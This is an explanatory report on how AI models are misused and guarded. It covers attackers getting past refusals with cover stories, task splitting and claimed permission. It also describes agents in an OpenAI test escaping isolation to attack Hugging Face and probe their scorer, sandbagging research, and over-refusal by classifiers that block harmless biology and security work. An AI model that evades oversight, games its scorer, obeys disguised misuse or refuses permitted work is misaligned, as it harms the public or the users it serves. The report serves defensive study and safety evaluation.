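Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. Of these, 67.3% were used to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The companies' published case studies cover far fewer accounts, but in much more detail.

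The most capable group described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) was a Russian espionage operation whose methods match those of the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It used Claude at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until it went undetected. This reverses an old advantage for defenders, who could once make attackers rework their malware by publishing a new detection rule.

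A group that runs its own model avoids the risk of exposing its work to a provider. MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group, took that risk when it sought Gemini's help with custom malware. When Gemini refused some requests, the group posed as a student finishing a university project or as the author of a paper. It then asked for help with a script that contained its control server's address and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used these details to disrupt the wider campaign.

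According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was evidently the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the user's report and found it on several platforms. The posts they found had almost no audience, and the most-viewed meme on one site had 108 views. The refusal did not stop the campaign, but the campaign achieved so little that it is hard to say whether ChatGPT's help would have mattered.

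Anthropic says its September 2026 report includes no malicious use of Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. All the other cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This fits the test results showing that Fable 5's guardrails are unusually strong. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 came out only in June, so attackers had much less time to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to notice.

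### The espionage campaign of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to automate nearly every part of an extortion scheme. Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much ransom to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025).

Three months later Anthropic reported a more ambitious operation, in which a suspected state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002 used Claude Code for espionage. Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the certification company AI CERTs' summary of the finding. People chose the targets and supervised.

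Some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation. Anthropic had the logs, and outsiders mostly had to rely on its account of them. The 90% figure is also easy to misread as a share of the skill or responsibility. It is a share of steps, and an agent may take hundreds of small steps to scan a network while a person makes one decision about whom to attack.

Cisco Talos has since analysed a toolkit called Hephaestus that can run an intrusion from first reconnaissance to lasting access without human intervention. It divides the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which receives a task that looks like a complete attack. Its operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused. The toolkit shows that attacks of the kind Anthropic described are practical, though it doesn't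 confirm the 90% figure for GTG-1002.

Anthropic now says that every class of attacker it investigates has adopted the same way of working. In one group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, one automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Some of these may not be real, since a model can report a flaw that isn't there, but the group did confirm several flaws in a separate security product in its own laboratory. In May 2026 Google reported the first attacker it had seen with an exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop for an unknown flaw. Google found the exploit before the attacker could use it widely, and may have prevented the attack.

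### Chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers on underground forums offer AI tools that they say will write malware or phishing messages without refusing. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that this market had matured and that almost every notable product advertised help with phishing. As with ordinary software, free versions carried advertisements and subscriptions added features such as image generation.

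Some of these products are not what their sellers claim. Xanthorox's seller advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for attacking computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group investigated it and reported in February 2026 that it was not custom-built. Google cites it as an example of how criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones such as Gemini instead. The seller of such a service is offering access to another developer's model, along with a way around its refusals. That developer can close the accounts behind the service or patch the weakness.

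Criminals also cheat each other's customers and the general public. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic investigated sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Stolen access is valuable because somebody else pays for the computing and the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Banning the account doesn't help much, since it belongs to a victim and the attacker has other keys. Vetting customers doesn't help much either if they don't protect their keys.

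### Harm without a bypass

Much of what criminals ask for is ordinary office work. OpenAI closed accounts used by a romance scam, probably based in Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and seductive messages, analyse their accounts, and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. OpenAI describes no jailbreak in this case, and a model that refused to translate flirtatious messages would also fail many honest users.

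A second network posed as law firms that recovered money for fraud victims. It mostly used ChatGPT for translation, but it also generated a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. A guardrail could reasonably block the card, but hardly the translations.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found malware, which it named HONESTCUE, that asks Gemini for short pieces of code and uses them to download and run more malware. The prompts are not malicious on their own, and Google doubts that anyone would consider them malicious without knowing where they came from.

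Stronger refusals would not prevent most of this harm, but companies can look for patterns across an account's activity, as OpenAI did with the scammers, and share what they find with the platforms where the victims are.

AI-written text also seems to matter less to propaganda than one might expect. OpenAI found that some posts from a Russian-linked operation received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because of the accounts that posted them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a later Russian operation in Latin America recruited local researchers, who wrote much of its published material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, including creating fake leaked documents.

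### Harmless reasons to bypass a model

Many people who bypass a guardrail mean no harm. Like the early hobbyists, they may be curious or annoyed by a needless refusal. A novelist may want to write a convincing poisoner, or a sex scene that a company's rules forbid. Many people who download altered models presumably have similar reasons, since known criminal use is far too small to explain how popular these models are.

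Security research is the hardest use to separate from crime. One person in the Cisco Talos logs appeared to be a legitimate bug hunter working for a private programme run through the company Bugcrowd. Their instructions to the model listed the permitted targets, the forbidden ones and the payment for each kind of flaw. The model cooperated throughout, and the work produced more than 40 documented findings. In many other logs, Talos could not tell whether "bug bounty" described the job or was a cover story. For example, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker seemed to do some genuine consultancy work but also had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, without success.

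Refusals can also give defenders good reason to bypass guardrails. When AI models escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's main hosted model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos.

### What observers can't see

Nobody knows what share of bypassed models' use is harmful. Threat investigators look for crime, so they have no reason to count harmless uses such as writing fiction. The 67.3% figure, for instance, comes from accounts that Anthropic had already banned for cyber misuse, so it doesn't measure how often people misuse Claude. It also doesn't measure how often hackers use Claude to write malware, because accounts used for that may be easier to detect.

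The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and that they are not typical. A company has more reason to publish cases in which it caught spies than cases it missed for a year. The Talos logs are less subject to this bias, but they come from attackers who were careless enough to expose them. People who use sophisticated jailbreaks may also be better at hiding their records, so the logs show that simple claims often suffice but don't rule out that skilled attackers use other methods. Cisco also sells products that protect companies when a model's guardrails fail.

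Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who used several developers' models for different parts of the same job. Logs also contain attackers' own claims, which may be false. The Cambodian scammers' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Even an accurate log can't show what an attacker would have managed without the model. Measuring that requires a comparison with people who don't have it.

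Companies cannot monitor models that people run on their own computers. OpenAI learned of the locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models mentioned in the Chinese campaign reports only because the user also had a ChatGPT account. If attackers switch to local models as open-weight models improve, companies could record less misuse even as total misuse rises.

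## Why does testing for worst-case misuse differ from testing intended use?

Testing intended use estimates how well a model handles ordinary users' requests on average. Testing for misuse looks for the worst result someone could deliberately get from it. A model that does well on average can still do terribly in the worst case. In FAR.AI's test, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for harmful help but complied almost every time when a jailbreak was used.

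### Two formulas

A developer testing intended use wants to know

average failure rate = Σ p(x) × f(x)

Here x is a request, p(x) is its share of ordinary traffic, and f(x) is the chance that the model fails on it, such as by giving a harmful answer. Σ means adding up the results for all requests. Rare requests hardly affect the total. If one request in a million always gets a dangerous answer, it adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate.

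A developer testing for misuse wants to know

worst case = max h(s), over every plan s for which c(s) ≤ B

A plan, s, covers everything an attacker does, including which requests to send, how to disguise them and what to try after a refusal. The skill, time and money it requires are c(s), and B is how much of these the attacker has. The chance that the plan produces the harmful result is h(s), and max means that only the plan that works best counts. The formula leaves out p(x), the share of ordinary traffic, because an attacker doesn't care how rarely other people send the same request.

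Developers can estimate a model's average performance in intended use from a random sample, with a known margin of error. They can't do this for the worst case, because nobody can list every possible attack. The best attack that testers find shows only that the worst case is at least that bad. The result of a misuse test therefore depends on the testers' skill and effort, and it means little unless they report how much time or money they spent. This is why AISI reports the hours its experts needed and FAR.AI reports the cost in dollars.

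### Three thousand requests without a failure

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 typical requests and the model never fails. If the true failure rate is f and the requests are independent, the chance of this is (1 − f)^3000, which drops to 5% when f is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%, but can't rule out a rate just below that.

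A failure rate of 0.1% may be fine for ordinary use. A customer who sends ten requests a day would see a failure about once every hundred days. But an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

With 5,000 attempts, the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once is over 99%. A larger test helps, but keeping that probability below 1% over 1,000 attempts requires a failure rate under about 0.001%, and showing that would take about 300,000 typical requests without a failure.

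Even this bound may not apply to an attacker, who chooses the requests. Suppose the model always fails on one unusual kind of request, which makes up one in every 2,000 requests in ordinary traffic. A test of 3,000 requests drawn at random from that traffic has a 22% chance of including none of that kind, while an attacker who knows about the failure needs only one attempt.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic. Repeating a request that the model always refuses will never work, and a company may close the attacker's account long before the thousandth attempt. The 63% illustrates how a low average failure rate can become a high chance of success for someone who keeps trying, but it is not a forecast.

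Some capability tests report both an average and the best result. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, according to AISI. It finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. The owner of a real network would worry more about those three than about the average. At that rate, an attacker who made three attempts would have about a 66% chance of at least one complete break-in.

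Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyberattack scenarios, but for a set of shorter tasks it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 at least once. The second figure would be less useful to a company that wanted to rely on the model every day, but it is more useful for judging what an attacker could eventually do with it.

### Why testers turn the guardrails off

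Refusals hide what a model can do, because a model that refuses a virology question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on one set of virology problems, so those scores partly reflect the models' willingness to answer. A developer who mistook refusal for ignorance might conclude that a model was too weak to need guardrails, even though its low score was due only to the guardrails.

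Guardrails may also fail. Someone may publish a universal jailbreak or steal the weights, or a programming error may let answers through, as happened with Anthropic's prototype classifiers. Testing without guardrails shows how much help an attacker could then get.

To test for worst-case misuse, laboratories use helpful-only models, which try to answer every request. Jailbreaking the finished model is a poor substitute, since some jailbreaks make the answers worse. An attacker could remove the refusals from an open-weight model and train it further, so the developer can do the same when testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

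The results of worst-case testing determine what a developer has to show next. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two ways of arguing that a model is safe to release. If the model can't do the dangerous task even without guardrails, the developer can rely on that inability. If it can, the developer has to show that the guardrails will prevent misuse.

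### Getting a model to do its best

Even a helpful-only model may do badly because of how testers set it up. Its performance depends on its instructions, the software tools it can use and how long testers let it work. Elicitation is the testers' effort to get the best performance out of the model.

AISI spent two weeks improving the setup around one leading model for cybersecurity tasks. Its staff rewrote the system prompt, improved the model's access to a command line and reorganised the agent so that it could manage longer jobs. They did not change the model, but its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a success rate of 25%. An attacker who made the same improvements could get almost eight times as much from a fixed budget.

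A test at a model's release can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, AISI found that new models with a basic setup had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. The advantage of a good setup was largest in late 2024 and had shrunk by late 2025, though AISI could not tell whether it would stay small. AISI has also warned that new third-party agent software may let users draw out abilities that a model did not show before.

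A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. As of December 2025, researchers had not detected a model intentionally sandbagging in a test without being told to, but the possibility is another reason to trust a low score less than a high one.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's December 2026 test of the two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards off, shows how much such a test can reveal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the simulated company network, which is better protected than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National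 Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and had a median usage cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

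Twelve successes in a row are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this reliably under the test's conditions. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of that result would be less than 5%. Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer runs than showing that it almost never will.

AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

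Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore indicates what attackers could gain by getting past OpenAI's guardrails, but not how likely they are to do so or to beat an active defender.

Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

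### Measuring uplift

A model's score doesn't show how much the model helps a person who can also use search engines and textbooks. An uplift study measures this by comparing a group given access to a model with a group that has only the internet.

AISI ran such a study on writing step-by-step laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because the whole interval is above 1, chance is an unlikely explanation.

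Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the result doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. Suppose 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a success rate of 54%. The ends of the interval correspond to 41% and 66%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without on biology problems that people could solve at a computer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, the novices with models beat the experts, who could use the internet but not AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

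The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. This suggests that the novices were not making full use of the models, and that the same models could provide more uplift as users become more skilled. Guardrails made little difference to most participants; 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information that could have harmful uses.

Knowing what to do in a laboratory is easier than doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and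 OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the central sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

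The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out some uplift. Only nine people completed the sequence, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been a large reduction or more than a doubling. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but its interval of 0.74 to 2.62 was also consistent with no effect.

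The other two studies measured planning and problem-solving, while the laboratory trial also measured practical work, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Newer models may make fewer of the factual mistakes that held participants back, but better answers won't necessarily give a novice the manual skill that laboratory work requires. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That link doesn't prove that extra use caused the success, because the most motivated people may have used the model more.

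Uplift studies also estimate an average across their participants. An attacker may be more persistent or better at using models than a typical participant. A trial in which almost everyone fails is therefore weak evidence of what the most capable few could achieve.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A developer has to combine these findings with evidence about the model's guardrails before deciding whether to release it. The developer can do so with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

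AISI's 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what its guardrails must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then lists the guardrails, including the measures that keep them effective over time. It gathers evidence that they work, some of which outsiders produce or check. It plans regular retests, since people will invent new jailbreaks after the release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and ideally lets others criticise its reasoning.

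Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through these steps for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The attacker in their example is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Red teamers try to get a representative set of harmful requests past the guardrails, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer leaves the red teamers' accounts open and adds to the recorded time what they would have lost to a ban, which it estimates in a separate test.

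The developer then calculates how much risk the model adds. In simplified form,

added risk per year = a × D × (P_guarded − P_none)

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. P_guarded is the chance that an attempt succeeds when attackers can use the model with its guardrails on, and P_none is the chance when the model isn't available. Both probabilities are averages over attackers, some of whom give up much sooner than others.

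The model's capability matters because it can shorten the work, and guardrails matter because they lengthen it again:

time needed with the guarded model = r / Q + E(r)

An attacker needs answers to r requests and would make Q requests a day without guardrails. E(r) is the number of days it takes to get those requests past the guardrails.

Suppose 50 novices a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage. They need answers to 200 requests and would make five a day, so an unguarded model would let them finish in 40 days. Guardrails add 60 days. Without the model, the work takes 200 days. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up early has none. These numbers are invented, as are the shares of attackers willing to keep going:

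| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who keep going that long | Successes per year | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 5% | 0.25 | $25 million |
| Model with guardrails | 100 | 20% | 1 | $100 million |
| Model without guardrails | 40 | 50% | 2.5 | $250 million |

The guarded model adds $75 million of expected damage a year, while an unguarded one would add $225 million, so the guardrails prevent two-thirds of the added risk. The added risk would triple if someone published a universal jailbreak that reduced the 60 extra days to almost nothing, and it would double if twice as many people attempted the attack. The developer can release the model only if the added risk is below a limit the developer set in advance.

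The harm from a new jailbreak would build up gradually, because attackers would still need time to use the answers. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that could repair its guardrails or restrict access within a month would act in time. The researchers acknowledge that a quick response doesn't work for harm that takes only a few requests or happens within days. This exception matters more now that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a protected test network in less than a day.

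The argument also applies only to the attackers it describes. A developer that has shown novices will give up still needs separate evidence about a funded team of experts.

### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the danger?

Worst-case tests leave out many obstacles an attacker would face. AISI said its earlier simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests in jailbreak tests may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The laboratory trial is an example of how a strong score on paper can mean little in practice.

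Cautious estimates also compound. If a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage from each and the added chance of success, its risk estimate becomes eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious tests risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

The main defense of worst-case tests is that they measure what could happen, which a developer needs to know before deciding how strong the guardrails should be. If the developer waited for evidence of actual misuse, some of the harm would already have happened, and it can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. Averaging over ordinary use would not correct the way worst-case tests exaggerate risk, because it leaves out attackers.

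Worst-case tests can also underestimate the danger. AISI substantially improved one model's results in two weeks, and attackers may have months, along with tools that did not exist during testing. Zhang and colleagues' participants got worse results with the models than the models could produce alone, so more skilled users could do more harm with the same system.

The objection is right that the Zero Energy result is not a forecast of how many companies Astra will help someone break into. It is a much weaker argument against running such tests, because developers can add the missing obstacles, such as defenders who respond to alarms, and measure how much difference they make. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. If a developer published its best estimate of the risk alongside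 its cautious one, others could judge how much of the difference was due to caution.

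## What do guardrails cost legitimate users?

A developer that designs guardrails for the worst case will also block people who mean no harm. This affects security professionals and biologists most, because their ordinary work can look much like an attacker's. Companies have tried to block fewer legitimate users by making their classifiers more precise and by offering vetted users models with fewer restrictions.

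### Choosing a threshold

A company chooses how high a classifier's score must be before the system blocks an exchange. Lowering this threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In this invented example, a service receives 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 50 |
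| Middle | 10 | 500 |
| Low | 2 | 5,000 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops eight more harmful requests and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or about 560 for each harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A company that wants to minimise the total damage should block a request if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, H is the damage from answering a harmful request, and C is the cost of blocking a harmless one. If H is a thousand times C, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Sending blocked requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, reduces C and so justifies blocking even more. But nobody knows H at all precisely, and the users who bear C don't choose the threshold.

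Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, a company needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Fable 5's safety margin

The cybersecurity classifiers for Anthropic's Fable 5 deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because if an attacker fools the classifier only slightly, the requests that get through are still ones Anthropic considers very unlikely to do harm.

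In July 2026 Anthropic published the policy behind these classifiers, which divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Policy for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
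| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

"Dual use" means that the same ability can help or harm. Suppose a hospital programmer who wants to fix security flaws in the booking software asks a model to find them. If the software is open source, an attacker can submit the same code with the same request, then use the answer to break into hospitals that haven't fixed the flaws. A classifier can't distinguish the two requests by their text.

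Anthropic's policy allowed Fable 5 to look for flaws that widely available models could also find, because defenders gain more from knowing about these than attackers do. Anthropic aimed to block searches for flaws that usually only top experts could find. The distinction is sensible, but a classifier would struggle to apply it because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find before someone has found it.

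### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal is when a model refuses harmless requests. The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench measure it with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. A language model labels each response as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share labeled as either kind of refusal.

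Current models rarely refuse XSTest prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found refusal rates between 0.4% and 2.8% for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to be more difficult. These figures count only refusals that the models wrote themselves, not blocks by separate classifiers, which caused most of the complaints about Fable 5.

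Specialists face more refusals than general benchmarks suggest. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts written to be legitimate research requests. The models refused 20% of the prompts and partially answered another 18%, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate prompts but only 51.9% of a borderline set, so its refusals did not depend only on risk.

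In June, a small test with no named author, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers also blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions. The test's author stresses that this is fewer than for high-school biology, but chance could explain a difference that small. Even with so few questions, the test is convincing evidence that the classifiers block high-school biology at a high rate. If the true rate were below about 82%, the chance of all 15 being blocked would be under 5%.

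In independent benchmark tests, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when testers counted its refusals as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Counting refusals this way moved it from second place to 94th.

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is compatible with all this because the figure averages over every user, and most users never ask about biology or hacking. As Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out, the average is of little use to someone whose questions tend to trigger the classifiers.

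### Complaints

Security professionals complained about Fable 5's guardrails within days of its release. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. TechCrunch reported the remark in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

Matt Suiche of the security start-up Tolmo told TechCrunch that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to the weaker model, according to AIChief. Perversely, this happened even though secure code prevents attacks. Suiche thought the filter mostly reacted to keywords, but called the problem understandable so early on. Keywords are probably not the whole explanation, because Fable 5 answered all 15 computer security questions in the exam test, and 10a Labs found that the classifiers responded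 to the overall pattern of a task.

Biologists had a different complaint, because Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 for drug discovery and then blocked almost all biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic accepted that the policy would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would also have kept it from users in every other field. OpenAI also concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

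Fable 5 launched with hidden safeguards against work on frontier language models, so users could not tell when they had been affected. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, but told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visible false positives are still better for users than hidden ones, because users can rephrase the question or try another model.

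### Tightening and loosening the classifiers

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards first became more disruptive for legitimate users, then less so. The classifier Anthropic added before restoring the model in July flags more harmless coding requests, but the company did not say how many more.

In August Anthropic loosened its biology classifier. The rewritten rules allow more everyday health questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result, and more help for doctors and nurses. Professional research remains blocked because harmless and harmful work can involve the same steps. The company gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

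The company first reported an 85% drop in biology-related rerouting, but later narrowed the claim to blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It didn't say in either version how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from more accurate classification and how much from accepting more risk.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of this drop comes from a policy change that lets users ask the model to find software flaws. Writing exploits for those flaws and penetration testing remain blocked.

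Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so the gap between their scores is a rough measure of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of 0.7 points on a test of scientific research, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The two tests cover different work, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards' effect on performance shrank between versions. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still said the safeguards on the company's public models blocked "most cyber work".

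### Verified access

Companies can avoid some false positives by checking who the user is. Many of the criminals in the Cisco Talos logs got help by typing that they had permission. With verified access, the company checks evidence before the conversation starts instead of relying on that claim.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that Mythos Preview would at first go only to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, and cites a *Financial Times* report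 that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access. Mythos 5 later replaced Mythos Preview.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded scheme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
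| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals have to show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants for the higher tiers also need evidence of their work and stricter security on their systems. Even the lowest tier requires customers to replace their API keys every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Every tier forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still run into false positives. A separate programme gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos models.

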